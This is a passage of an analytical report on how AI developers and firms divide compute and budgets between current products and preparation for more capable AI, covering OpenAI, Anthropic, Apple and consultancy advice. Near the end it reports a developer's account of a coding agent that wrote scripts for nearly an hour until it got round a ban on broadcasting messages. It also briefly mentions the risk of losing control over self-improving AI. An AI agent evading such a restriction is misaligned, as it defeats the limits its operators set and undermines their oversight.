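A survey could ask about the division directly, by asking firms which AI expenses they would cancel if they knew that AI would never improve. The insurer would keep the assistant, stop writing tests for future models and perhaps continue some record cleaning. Whatever it cancelled would be spending on preparation alone. Executives would have to estimate the staff time involved, and some would answer carelessly, but they would not have to forecast anything. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year from 2026, which would be often enough to see whether firms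 devote more to preparation as the models improve.

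## How AI developers divide computing power and money

Compute is an AI developer's largest expense, and made up about 70 per cent of Anthropic's costs in 2025. Developers use each hour on a chip either to serve customers or to do research, so the split shows fairly directly how they weigh present products against future models. By contrast, most companies' accounts contain little information about how they divide their AI budgets.

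### One pool of chips

Developers often revisit this split. Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate compute, according to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, a newsletter article that draws on interviews with people at the company. Developers have to ration compute because they do not have enough. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and said the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

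Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Anthropic may not be able to use the chips that run it there for research instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money behind AI, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that these chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Companies that own their chips can also rent them to rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic that its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, then cannot use. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. This brings SpaceX dependable income, but the chips will help a competitor build its models.

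### How OpenAI's split changed

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took about 74 per cent of the two combined. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents included $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. Assuming three would raise the research share only to 77 per cent.

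Microsoft's spending matters more. It paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products, and the $1.8 billion excludes that cost. Epoch thinks the cost may have been smaller than OpenAI's own inference bill. If the two were equal, research would have taken only 58 per cent of all the compute used for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its reported spending on cloud compute that year was $16.3 billion, which would mean about $8 billion for each. On that estimate, research spending rose by about 60 per cent even though its share fell, while inference spending more than quadrupled as OpenAI served far more users.

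Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and other equipment. After small adjustments, 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100s. But many of OpenAI's chips were newer models that do about two and a half times as much work for less than one and a half times the power. Taking these into account, Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on cloud spending and rental prices, was 1.64 million.

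That agreement makes the total more credible, but we can't tell from electricity use how OpenAI divided it. The figures for the split come from leaked and reported accounts.

### Four developers compared

Epoch AI based its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending on December 2025 reports in The Information, a technology publication. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion training models, all of which Epoch counts as research compute. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was 40 per cent, so the other 60 per cent, or $2.7 billion, must have gone on inference. Staff and everything else cost the remaining $2.9 billion.

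Epoch had better documents for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, because both had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table's last column compares the revenue left after paying for inference with the cost of research compute. The figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, $13.07 billion, comes from accounts that reached the press, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes.

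| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share of compute | Share of research compute that remaining revenue could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | 44% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% | 11% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% | 10% |

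Research compute made up 42 per cent of all expenses at Anthropic, 45 per cent at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai. Inference made up 28, 12 and 3 per cent respectively.

A high research share can be a sign of ambition or of weak sales, so we can't conclude from Z.ai's share that it cares most about the future. Its revenue in those six months was $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. A developer whose customers run its models on their own machines would also report little inference, however popular the models were.

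None of the four developers earned enough from customers to pay for its research compute, even before counting salaries. Investors, who were paying for future models, covered the difference. A developer that lost their confidence would have had to cut research or find more customers quickly.

### Anthropic's compute in 2026

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers, down from 40 per cent in 2025. The share for customers fell even as Anthropic's revenue multiplied, whereas at OpenAI the share for research had fallen as the number of users grew.

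Anthropic could do this because each dollar it spent on inference earned much more than before. In 2025 it took in about $1.67 for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent less than $3 billion on serving customers, and its revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion. Serving each customer may have become cheaper, or customers may have paid more for better models, in which case earlier research helped pay for more research.

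*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent in the second quarter. Anthropic bought $5 billion of this compute under short-term agreements, which it says cost significantly more than long-term ones. It does not say how much more, but a premium of 50 per cent would have added about $1.7 billion to the bill. Without that premium, compute would have taken about 48 per cent of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Buying compute at short notice could therefore explain the whole increase, if Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter.

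Anthropic had been more cautious than OpenAI about buying compute in advance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 of companies that "pull the risk dial too far", and said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei underestimated demand. In real-options terms, Anthropic kept the option to wait, then paid a high price for the short-term compute it needed. This does not prove that its caution was wrong, because a developer that buys too much has to pay for idle chips. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

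It no longer buys compute cautiously. By the third quarter its compute bill was close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI still had the larger budget, having committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

### Why research compute is not all preparation

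Research compute covers everything from speculative experiments to small improvements in chatbots due for release soon. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs, which produce the models customers eventually use, took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The figure was 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

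To estimate a final run's cost, Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations the run needed by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly cost of renting a chip. Because chips are idle much of the time, Denain and Wu assumed that most training used between 15 and 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed. Their estimates have wide error bars. Chips are probably idle more often during experiments, so experiments would account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

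Experimenting is exploration in March's sense, but many experiments test ingredients for the next model rather than pursue a distant goal. Denain and Wu compare each period's research spending with the models released about three months later, so they clearly expect much of it to reach customers soon. Experimenting also helps companies behind the leaders, which can see which ideas worked and skip some of the failures. This may be why MiniMax put a larger share into final runs, but the evidence is weak, because Z.ai was also behind and did not.

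Research can also make the chips themselves go further. In a video for investors, transcribed by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a developer train an equally good model with fewer chips:

effective compute = physical capacity × compute multipliers

A developer that discovers a more efficient way to train models can decide afterwards whether to use the savings for current customers or for frontier development. Suppose it has 160 units of compute, with 100 for research and 60 for customers. A discovery with a multiplier of 4 would let it do the same training with 25 units, leaving 135 for customers. It could instead keep the original split and train a model that would previously have needed 400 units.

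Inference is just as hard to classify, because developers use their own finished models for research. An agent that runs an experiment uses chips in the same way as one that fixes a customer's website, but only the website work is near-term use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, 250 working days of use would cost $150,000 per researcher.

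Anthropic has begun to publish figures that separate some of these activities. It proposed several measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of research that AI does and how a developer allocates compute. It estimated that, in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research compute and safety work about 6 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). These figures cover compute already used, unlike the share that OpenAI promised for safety in 2023.

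The safety figure allows a rough estimate of spending on protection. Anthropic's compute cost an average of about $760 million a week in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research, safety work used about $30 million of compute a week. But the safety figure covers only one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. Compute is also a poor measure of work done mostly by people, such as investigating incidents or planning for emergencies. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff that quarter, and a breakdown of their time would be at least as informative.

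### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI shows how much the division can change within the research budget. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which did better than OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, describes the consequences of the company's focus on ChatGPT, drawing on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that, over several months, researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little computing power to test their ideas. The teams behind the image and video generators DALL-E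 and Sora felt neglected.

The article links the departures of several senior OpenAI staff to the change in strategy. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without losing what they learned earlier, and people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had refused him more compute and staff. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, went to Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

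Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took the "majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

Chen's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate for 2025, because long-term research could not have taken more than half of OpenAI's compute if research of every kind took only half. The split may have moved back towards research by early 2026, or Chen may not have been counting the compute that served customers. Even then, he must have counted most work on language models as foundational. His critics were complaining that OpenAI funded little besides language models. Chen and his critics could therefore both be right about how OpenAI used its chips and disagree about what counts as long-term research.

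The dispute with Tworek was also partly scientific. According to people familiar with it, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought language models were more promising than Tworek's approach. If Pachocki was right, refusing Tworek the compute was good preparation for more capable AI. But the refusal also fits March's account of how managers drift in good faith towards familiar methods. One former employee told the Financial Times that the race to have the best model every quarter pushed companies towards "what you know best".

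OpenAI narrowed its work further in March 2026, when it announced that it would close the Sora video app as part of a wider retreat from side projects in favour of coding agents and business customers. The change helped present revenue, since companies pay well for coding agents. It also brought OpenAI closer to the automated researcher that Chen had described as the goal of its research plan, because a system that writes and tests software is a large part of one. Exploratory research outside language models lost out, as perhaps did some protection of users, if the account of Vallone's departure is accurate.

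OpenAI did well commercially in the following months. By August 2026 its revenue had reached a rate of over $40 billion a year, triple the rate a year earlier (Josh You and Lynette Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The code red may have helped OpenAI, but the company also roughly tripled its compute budget, and any benefit from the research it refused to fund would probably have come later.

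### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money would cover about two years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, or about one year if compute spending kept growing fourfold a year.

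In the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities" of compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. They probably count different things, because adding the SpaceX agreements and $125.2 billion of data centre rent to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion. A week later, in an amended filing, Anthropic gave a total of more than $895 billion, which includes some spending on things other than compute.

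Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of these costs before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and much of it comes from customers who pay by usage and have made no long-term commitment. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about this mismatch.

These commitments affect Anthropic's choice between present use and preparation because they are so large that it needs sales to grow rapidly, whatever its researchers would prefer. It can move a chip from serving customers to research in a day, but it must pay for the chip either way. Suppliers carry some of the risk. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults.

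Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to this pressure. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $17 billion and spent $11.6 billion on compute and staff together, yet it reported a net loss of $23.3 billion. Computing costs therefore cannot explain most of the loss, although Rubio-Licht says they do. Much of it may well come from the accounting effect that Mowshowitz uses to explain an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the recorded value of those notes rose with the share price.

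Anthropic also depends on competitors for chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own stakes in it and buy its models, but they also sell their own AI. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". To prepare for this, it made Claude run on four families of chips. This took years, and many people at the time thought it was not worth the effort, according to Brown. It is the same kind of readiness as an insurer's replaceable software, and better AI has made it less work. Adding a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but in 2026 the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help.

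#### The plan to automate research

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. In his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Brown gave investors the commercial reason, saying he expects Claude to discover compute multipliers by itself, at an increasing rate.

At this point, frontier development is almost indistinguishable from ordinary business strategy. A coding agent earns money from customers this year, speeds up Anthropic's research and brings closer the event that forecasters consider the most likely route to transformative AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems, and that securing and monitoring those systems would then matter much more.

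Amodei has called for developers to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down on its own. That makes sense if Anthropic expects the first company to automate AI research will win, because holding back compute would then seem to help its rivals.

#### Who can change the division

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. However, it sets no minimum for safety research or maximum for frontier development, so directors could defend very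 different budgets as a reasonable balance.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. In most other shareholder votes, the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special share. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so he expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to overseeing a company in general than to judging AI safety.

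The trust's influence on the compute budget is therefore indirect. Trustees could replace directors who neglected safety, but someone would first have to tell them how the company was using its chips. The new measurements could help if Anthropic published them regularly and outsiders checked them. Anthropic has also started an annual assessment of itself, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the first of its five goals is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. It is hard to predict whether shareholders' money would change the balance, because the founders' votes protect them from impatient investors but the company still has to pay for compute.

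### Apple's smaller bet

Apple trains some models of its own, but in January 2026 it agreed with Google on a multi-year partnership to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Apple's total capital spending, including shops and offices, was about $12.7 billion in the financial year to September 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent nearly twice that in a single quarter.

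Apple can rent a model because it makes most of its money from devices and the services that run on them. It needs AI good enough to keep customers buying iPhones, but it does not need to own the best model. In Tewari's terms, its upgrade capture could be high if the agreement gives it each new version of Gemini and its software can make use of them. Anthropic has no such business to rely on, and its customers could switch to a competitor within days if its models fell far behind.

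OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple differ in too many ways for their results to show which division is best. They sell different things and raise money differently, and any of them could have made a good decision and had bad luck. The comparison also leaves out companies that failed because they divided their resources badly. The cases can still disprove sweeping claims. A company can offer AI to more than a billion device owners without training a leading model, and Anthropic's accounts show that fast sales growth need not reduce the share of compute that goes to research.

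Apple saves money but depends on Google, which also makes Android, the software on most of the iPhone's competitors. Two suppliers of roughly equal quality would keep the price down, as in Cabral and Dezső's model, and Apple could threaten to switch. If one developer used AI to automate its own research and moved far ahead, it could raise its price or keep its best model for its own products. Apple would then have to pay whatever the developer asked or try to catch up with far fewer chips and much less experience using them. By spending little, Apple is therefore betting that several companies will keep selling good models, which is a separate question from how soon transformative AI will arrive.

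## What strategy advice recommends

Managers outside the AI industry get much of their advice from firms that sell consulting, research subscriptions or AI itself. These firms all gain when a reader decides to act and ask for help. Their documents are still useful to compare because the firms disagree on when to spend, what to build and whether forecasts of more capable AI matter.

### The main recommendations

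Boston Consulting Group (BCG) argues in *The Cost of Caution with AI Investments* (July 2026) that caution about AI spending is becoming a competitive disadvantage. It advises companies to concentrate money on a few core functions, raise some of it through ordinary cost-cutting, and invest before they have worked out every return. BCG estimates that about 70 per cent of the value comes from changing people's work and 30 per cent from technology, data and algorithms.

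A second BCG document from the same month puts more weight on timing. Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner (2026), in *The Second Mover Advantage*, argue that the first companies to adopt AI overpaid for immature technology, while the last will get no advantage from it because everyone else will have it too. They describe three curves and combine them:

net reward = value realised × differentiation − cost of entry

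Value realised is how much of AI's promise a firm obtains, and differentiation is how far this sets it apart from rivals. The cost of entry has fallen steeply. Levin and colleagues put the price of a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at about $30 in 2021, under $2 in 2024 and 25 cents or less now. They think the net reward peaks in 2025 and 2026, and that latecomers are at a disadvantage from 2027. They say software development is at its peak and customer service is closer to losing its advantage. They expect finance and procurement to peak in 18 to 36 months, so they advise firms to start preparing their data for these now.

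Levin and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are illustrations, so the dates are a matter of judgement. The formula also implies that a late firm should never adopt, because differentiation is zero and the net reward is negative once every rival has the technology, even though a firm that refused would have higher costs than its rivals. The curves also treat AI as a single technology that matures once. If new models keep making new tasks possible, firms will have further chances to move second.

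Forrester tells firms to ignore AGI timelines through 2027. It recommends using today's AI first in processes where experiments are safe, and building the ability to reorganise work before spending more on technology. BCG's emphasis on spending is almost the opposite, although both say most of the effort should go into people and processes.

Forrester has changed its view of AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (September 2026), its analysts declare that OpenAI's Astra model meets the definition of AGI they had set 13 months earlier. They had not expected this stage, the first of four, until 2027 at the earliest. They tell managers to change their plans and to ask what they would do differently if a more independent form of AGI appeared next year. Both Forrester's earlier advice and its later advice are against waiting, but they differ on whether a planning meeting should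 discuss timelines. The early arrival is a good argument for the later advice.

*5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, from the research firm Gartner, sets out five views of AGI without choosing between them: that it is coming, impossible, unpredictable, irrelevant, or useful mainly as a vision. For most of these views, it names signs to watch for. For example, someone who thinks AGI is impossible should expect advances to slow, but the rapid growth of METR's time horizons is evidence against a slowdown. Other signs are too vague to justify an insurer moving money, such as AGI's appearance in companies' mission statements, which Gartner suggests would support the "vision" view.

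The consulting firm Bain tells executives that they don't need a roadmap. It criticises pilots because companies usually give them easy problems and generous resources. It recommends "micro-battles" instead, in which a team takes on a hard and valuable process and starts with the part most likely to fail. This is good advice about experiments, whether or not a company needs a roadmap. EY's *Is AGI the inevitable next step for businesses?* advises more patience. It predicts that AGI will arrive but then struggle with companies' contradictory records and unwritten knowledge, so it recommends working on data quality and access controls first and warns that returns will come slowly.

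Benartzi and Puntoni, two business professors writing for the Wharton School, show how much an AI company's estimated value depends on assumptions. A company that will produce $100 of value in five years is worth $62 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If it instead produces $50 in ten years and the discount rate is 20 per cent, it is worth $8 today. The longer delay alone would reduce the $62 to $39. The professors nevertheless tell executives to act now, by investing their own time.

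#### Building for models that do not exist yet

Engineers give the boldest advice. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp, a financial software company, chief technology officer Rahul Sengottuvelu says his teams try to build for the models of three to six months ahead. A product designed for today's model may be too late by the time it ships. Ramp had repeatedly built software to compensate for a model's weaknesses, then removed it when a better model made it unnecessary.

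Ramp now gives its AI agents more tools and information and fewer instructions on how to do the work. If a task fails, the team may wait for the next model. Sengottuvelu accepts that this approach has a limit, because the product also has to work today or there will be no business. The approach suits a software company that can release a change every day. An insurer that needs months to get a claims process approved would have to guess much further ahead and would lose more if it guessed wrong.

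### Whether higher spending makes firms more profitable

To support its call for more spending, BCG says in *The Cost of Caution* that the companies best prepared for the future commit 1.7 per cent of revenue to AI, while laggards commit 0.8 per cent. It also says that companies with deeper AI integration have profit margins 60 per cent higher than their peers', three times the cost reduction and 2.7 times the return on invested capital.

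The two spending figures appear to come from a different comparison. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a January survey of 2,360 executives, gives 0.8 per cent as the average for all companies in 2025 and 1.7 per cent as the planned average for 2026. BCG's *Driving Sustained Structural Cost Advantage with Applied AI* (2026), also from July, again presents them as averages for successive years. BCG may have separate data on leaders and laggards that happen to match, but a mix-up is more likely. If so, a company that raised its spending to 1.7 per cent would only match the average.

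The profit figures come from *The Widening AI Value Gap* (Apotheker, Beauchene and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2025 survey of 1,250 executives. It scores each company on 41 capabilities and compares the top 5 per cent, about 60 companies it calls "future-built", with the bottom 60 per cent, the laggards. Future-built companies planned to invest about 120 per cent more in AI than laggards. They also planned to spend 26 per cent more on information technology (IT). That difference equalled almost 1 per cent of revenue, which implies that laggards planned to spend a little under 4 per cent of revenue on IT. On average, companies put 5 per cent of their IT budget into AI, which suggests that laggards spent about 0.2 per cent of revenue on AI and future-built companies about 0.4 per cent. These estimates are well below the January survey's 0.8 and 1.7 per cent. That survey's broader definition,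 which included training and outside partners, may partly explain the gap.

More fundamentally, the comparison can't show what caused the profits. A company with high margins can afford to spend more on AI, and good managers may produce both high margins and successful AI projects. Future-built companies also had 3.5 times as many patents, so many were probably strong innovators already. Their shareholder returns were 3.6 times as high over three years, but that period began in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

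Apotheker and colleagues also define future-built companies as those that consistently generate substantial value from AI, so it isn't surprising that these companies report more value from it. The cost reductions are executives' own estimates for the parts of the business that use AI. The profit margins come from financial databases and are more reliable, but Apotheker and colleagues note that company performance has "multiple drivers beyond AI".

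If laggards earn a margin of 10 per cent, future-built companies earn 16 per cent. Suppose the future-built companies spend an extra 0.9 per cent of revenue on AI. By a rough calculation, each extra dollar would have to add about $6.70 to yearly profit, after covering its own cost, for AI to account for the whole gap in margins. Some projects may do this, but it is a very high average. A better test of AI's effect would match companies that had similar margins and growth before they invested, then follow them for several years.

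### Seven criteria

The advice conflicts less once one looks at the reasons behind it. Seven criteria recur, though no adviser uses them all.

| Criterion | How a manager could measure it |
|---|---|
| Present return | Cost per case with the system, compared with similar cases handled without it |
| Reversibility | Money lost, and weeks needed, if the firm stopped next month |
| Upgrade capture | Gain from putting a new model into the existing system, divided by the gain from rebuilding the system around it |
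| Lasting learning | Share of test cases, records and procedures still in use after a change of model |
| Rivals' moves | Customers lost to competitors that AI has made cheaper or faster |
| Triggers | A test result, with a date, that releases more money, and another that ends the project |
| Worst-case loss | The most the system could lose before someone noticed and stopped it |

Evidence on the returns from today's AI depends heavily on how success is defined. Benartzi and Puntoni compare a survey in which about 75 per cent of 800 executives reported benefits such as higher productivity with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which 5 per cent of firms had a measurable gain in profit. A manager can get better evidence than either by randomly assigning a month's cases to staff with and without the system.

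#### What survives a change of model

The best experimental evidence is on upgrade capture, and most of it concerns coding agents. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and information and controls how it works. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, reports that when developers kept the same harness and changed only the model, the share of software problems solved rose from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. With the best harness listed for models of that newer generation, the share was 77.6 per cent. The old harness therefore gained 24.2 of a possible 28.6 percentage points, a capture of about 0.85, which is far above the 0.48 that deployment needed in Tewari's example.

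Elaborate harnesses may add little when the model is strong. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four complex harnesses with a simple one that let a single agent read files, write them and run commands. Agents had 24 hours to solve machine learning problems. With the same model and the same time, none of the complex harnesses did significantly better than the simple one. On the smallest model, one of them was slightly ahead, which is consistent with weaker models needing more help. When three agents worked in parallel and could message each other, the share of attempts good enough for a medal in the original human competitions fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

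However, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) finds that a small set of general working procedures still helped an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent strong model, even on tests they weren't designed for, though the agent used more computing. A firm should therefore keep some additions around its model, but prefer simple ones that engineers can remove in an afternoon. All three studies also concern tasks that a computer can check. An insurer's system includes approval rules and staff habits too, so its capture is probably lower.

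Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. Several interviewees said an update to a supplier's model had changed their agent's behaviour without any change on their part. Rules written to compensate for an older model sometimes limited its successor. One interviewee expected fast checks and good management of the agent's information to remain useful, but superficial workarounds to disappear with the next release.

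Testing is therefore a better investment than most workarounds, but the tests need updating. One interviewee found that a public benchmark stopped being useful within about three months because developers optimised their models for it. Private test cases stay useful for longer. At Ramp, Sengottuvelu wants staff to know exactly which tasks current models fail at, so that they can try those tasks again on the next model.

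Writing for BCG, Apotheker and colleagues recommend investing in data and staff skills because these keep their value whichever supplier a firm uses. They found that only 4 per cent of firms relied on one supplier for all their AI, so most seem to have kept some ability to switch suppliers.

#### Rivals and stopping rules

The evidence about rivals is much thinner. Levin and colleagues cite a forecast that BCG made with OpenAI, in which carmakers that act decisively gain up to 20 per cent in sales by 2030 and those that wait lose up to 15 per cent. The forecast doesn't measure anything that has already happened. Weeds showed that competition can make firms invest earlier or later, so economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. A manager could ask former customers why they left and note whether they mention faster service or lower prices from a rival's AI.

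Few companies seem to have good rules for when to stop. In BCG's January survey, 94 per cent of organisations said they would continue investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. Levin and colleagues present this as a sign that it is time to invest. Adner and Levinthal, who warned about projects that nobody will end, would see it as a reason to worry, although some of these firms may simply be patient.

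#### Worst-case loss and protection

The worst-case loss is easier to limit than to predict. If a claims agent can pay out at most $200,000 a day and auditors would detect a fault within three days, wrong payments cannot exceed $600,000. Stolen customer data could cost far more, so the agent should have access only to the records it needs. Ramp, for example, looks for tasks where it knows the worst outcome in advance, and gives agents only the access they need. Sengottuvelu says these layers of defence let the company move faster, which is consistent with Choi's finding that better controls can make more capable AI worth buying.

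Some developers are less careful. One told Lyu and colleagues, when discussing the risks, that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. Prompt instructions are a weak safeguard against such workarounds. In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents rated it effective to enforce serious limits in the software itself, through restricted access and human approval.

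Most of the strategy documents pay little attention to protection.

| Document | What it includes on protection |
|---|---|
| BCG, *The Cost of Caution* | Governance, as one item of spending |
| Levin and colleagues | People set quality limits for coding agents |
| BCG, January survey | Executives' worries about security and loss of control, and a call for governance that adapts as AI gains autonomy |
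| Apotheker and colleagues | Security safeguards and human oversight of agents |
| Forrester, on reorganising work | Experiments in safe processes |
| Gartner | Nothing |
| Bain | Nothing |
| Benartzi and Puntoni | Nothing |
| EY | Access control, privacy and human oversight |
| Anthropic, with Ramp | Restricted access and limits on the worst outcome |

The protection discussed in these documents is mostly security and oversight for the AI a firm is about to install. This also helps against later systems, but none of the documents includes advice on preparing for severe disruption from far more capable AI. Forrester has come closer in other work, where its analysts examined a "doom scenario" in 2026 to judge how worried companies should be. The general neglect is surprising because 53 per cent of the executives in BCG's survey put privacy and cybersecurity among their top three concerns about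 AI. That share had fallen by 12 percentage points in a year when planned spending doubled.

### An insurer with $10 million

BCG's January survey found that insurers planned to spend 1.9 per cent of revenue on AI in 2026, which is about $10 million for an insurer with revenue of about $530 million. Suppose such an insurer can spend the money on an AI agent that handles claims, on better data and evaluation methods, or on plans for severe disruption. It considers two cases over the next five years. On the long timeline, AI improves gradually. On the short timeline, a system arrives after two years that can settle even disputed injury claims as well as an experienced employee, and it replaces whatever agent the insurer has.

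All the values below are invented, in millions of dollars, and ignore interest.

| Use of the money | Cost | Value, long timeline | Value, short timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for simple claims | 3 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Same agent extended to other routine claims | 4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Clean recent records and a file of test cases | 2 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Older records and harder test cases | 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
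| Basic disruption plan | 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Fuller disruption plan | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The agent saves $1.8 million a year on simple claims and another $1.2 million a year once it is extended. These savings last five years on the long timeline and two on the short one. Better records and tests prevent some wrong payments on both timelines. On the short timeline, they also let the insurer adopt the new system sooner, which would save $10 million a year. The first stage of data work brings adoption forward by six months, and the second by another three.

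The disruption plan covers events such as a flood of convincing fake claims or an attacker taking over the claims system. It includes a second supplier and a rehearsed way of paying claims by hand. The insurer thinks such an event would cost $60 million, and puts the chance of one at 5 per cent on the long timeline and 20 per cent on the short one. The basic plan halves the loss, and the fuller plan saves another $10 million.

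On the long timeline, the insurer should spend $7 million on the agent, $2 million on data and tests, and $1 million on the disruption plan. On the short timeline, those amounts should be $3 million, $5 million and $2 million. The two budgets share $6 million, so the timeline affects only the other $4 million. That money should go to extending the agent if the chance of the short timeline is below 46 per cent, and to more preparation if it is above.

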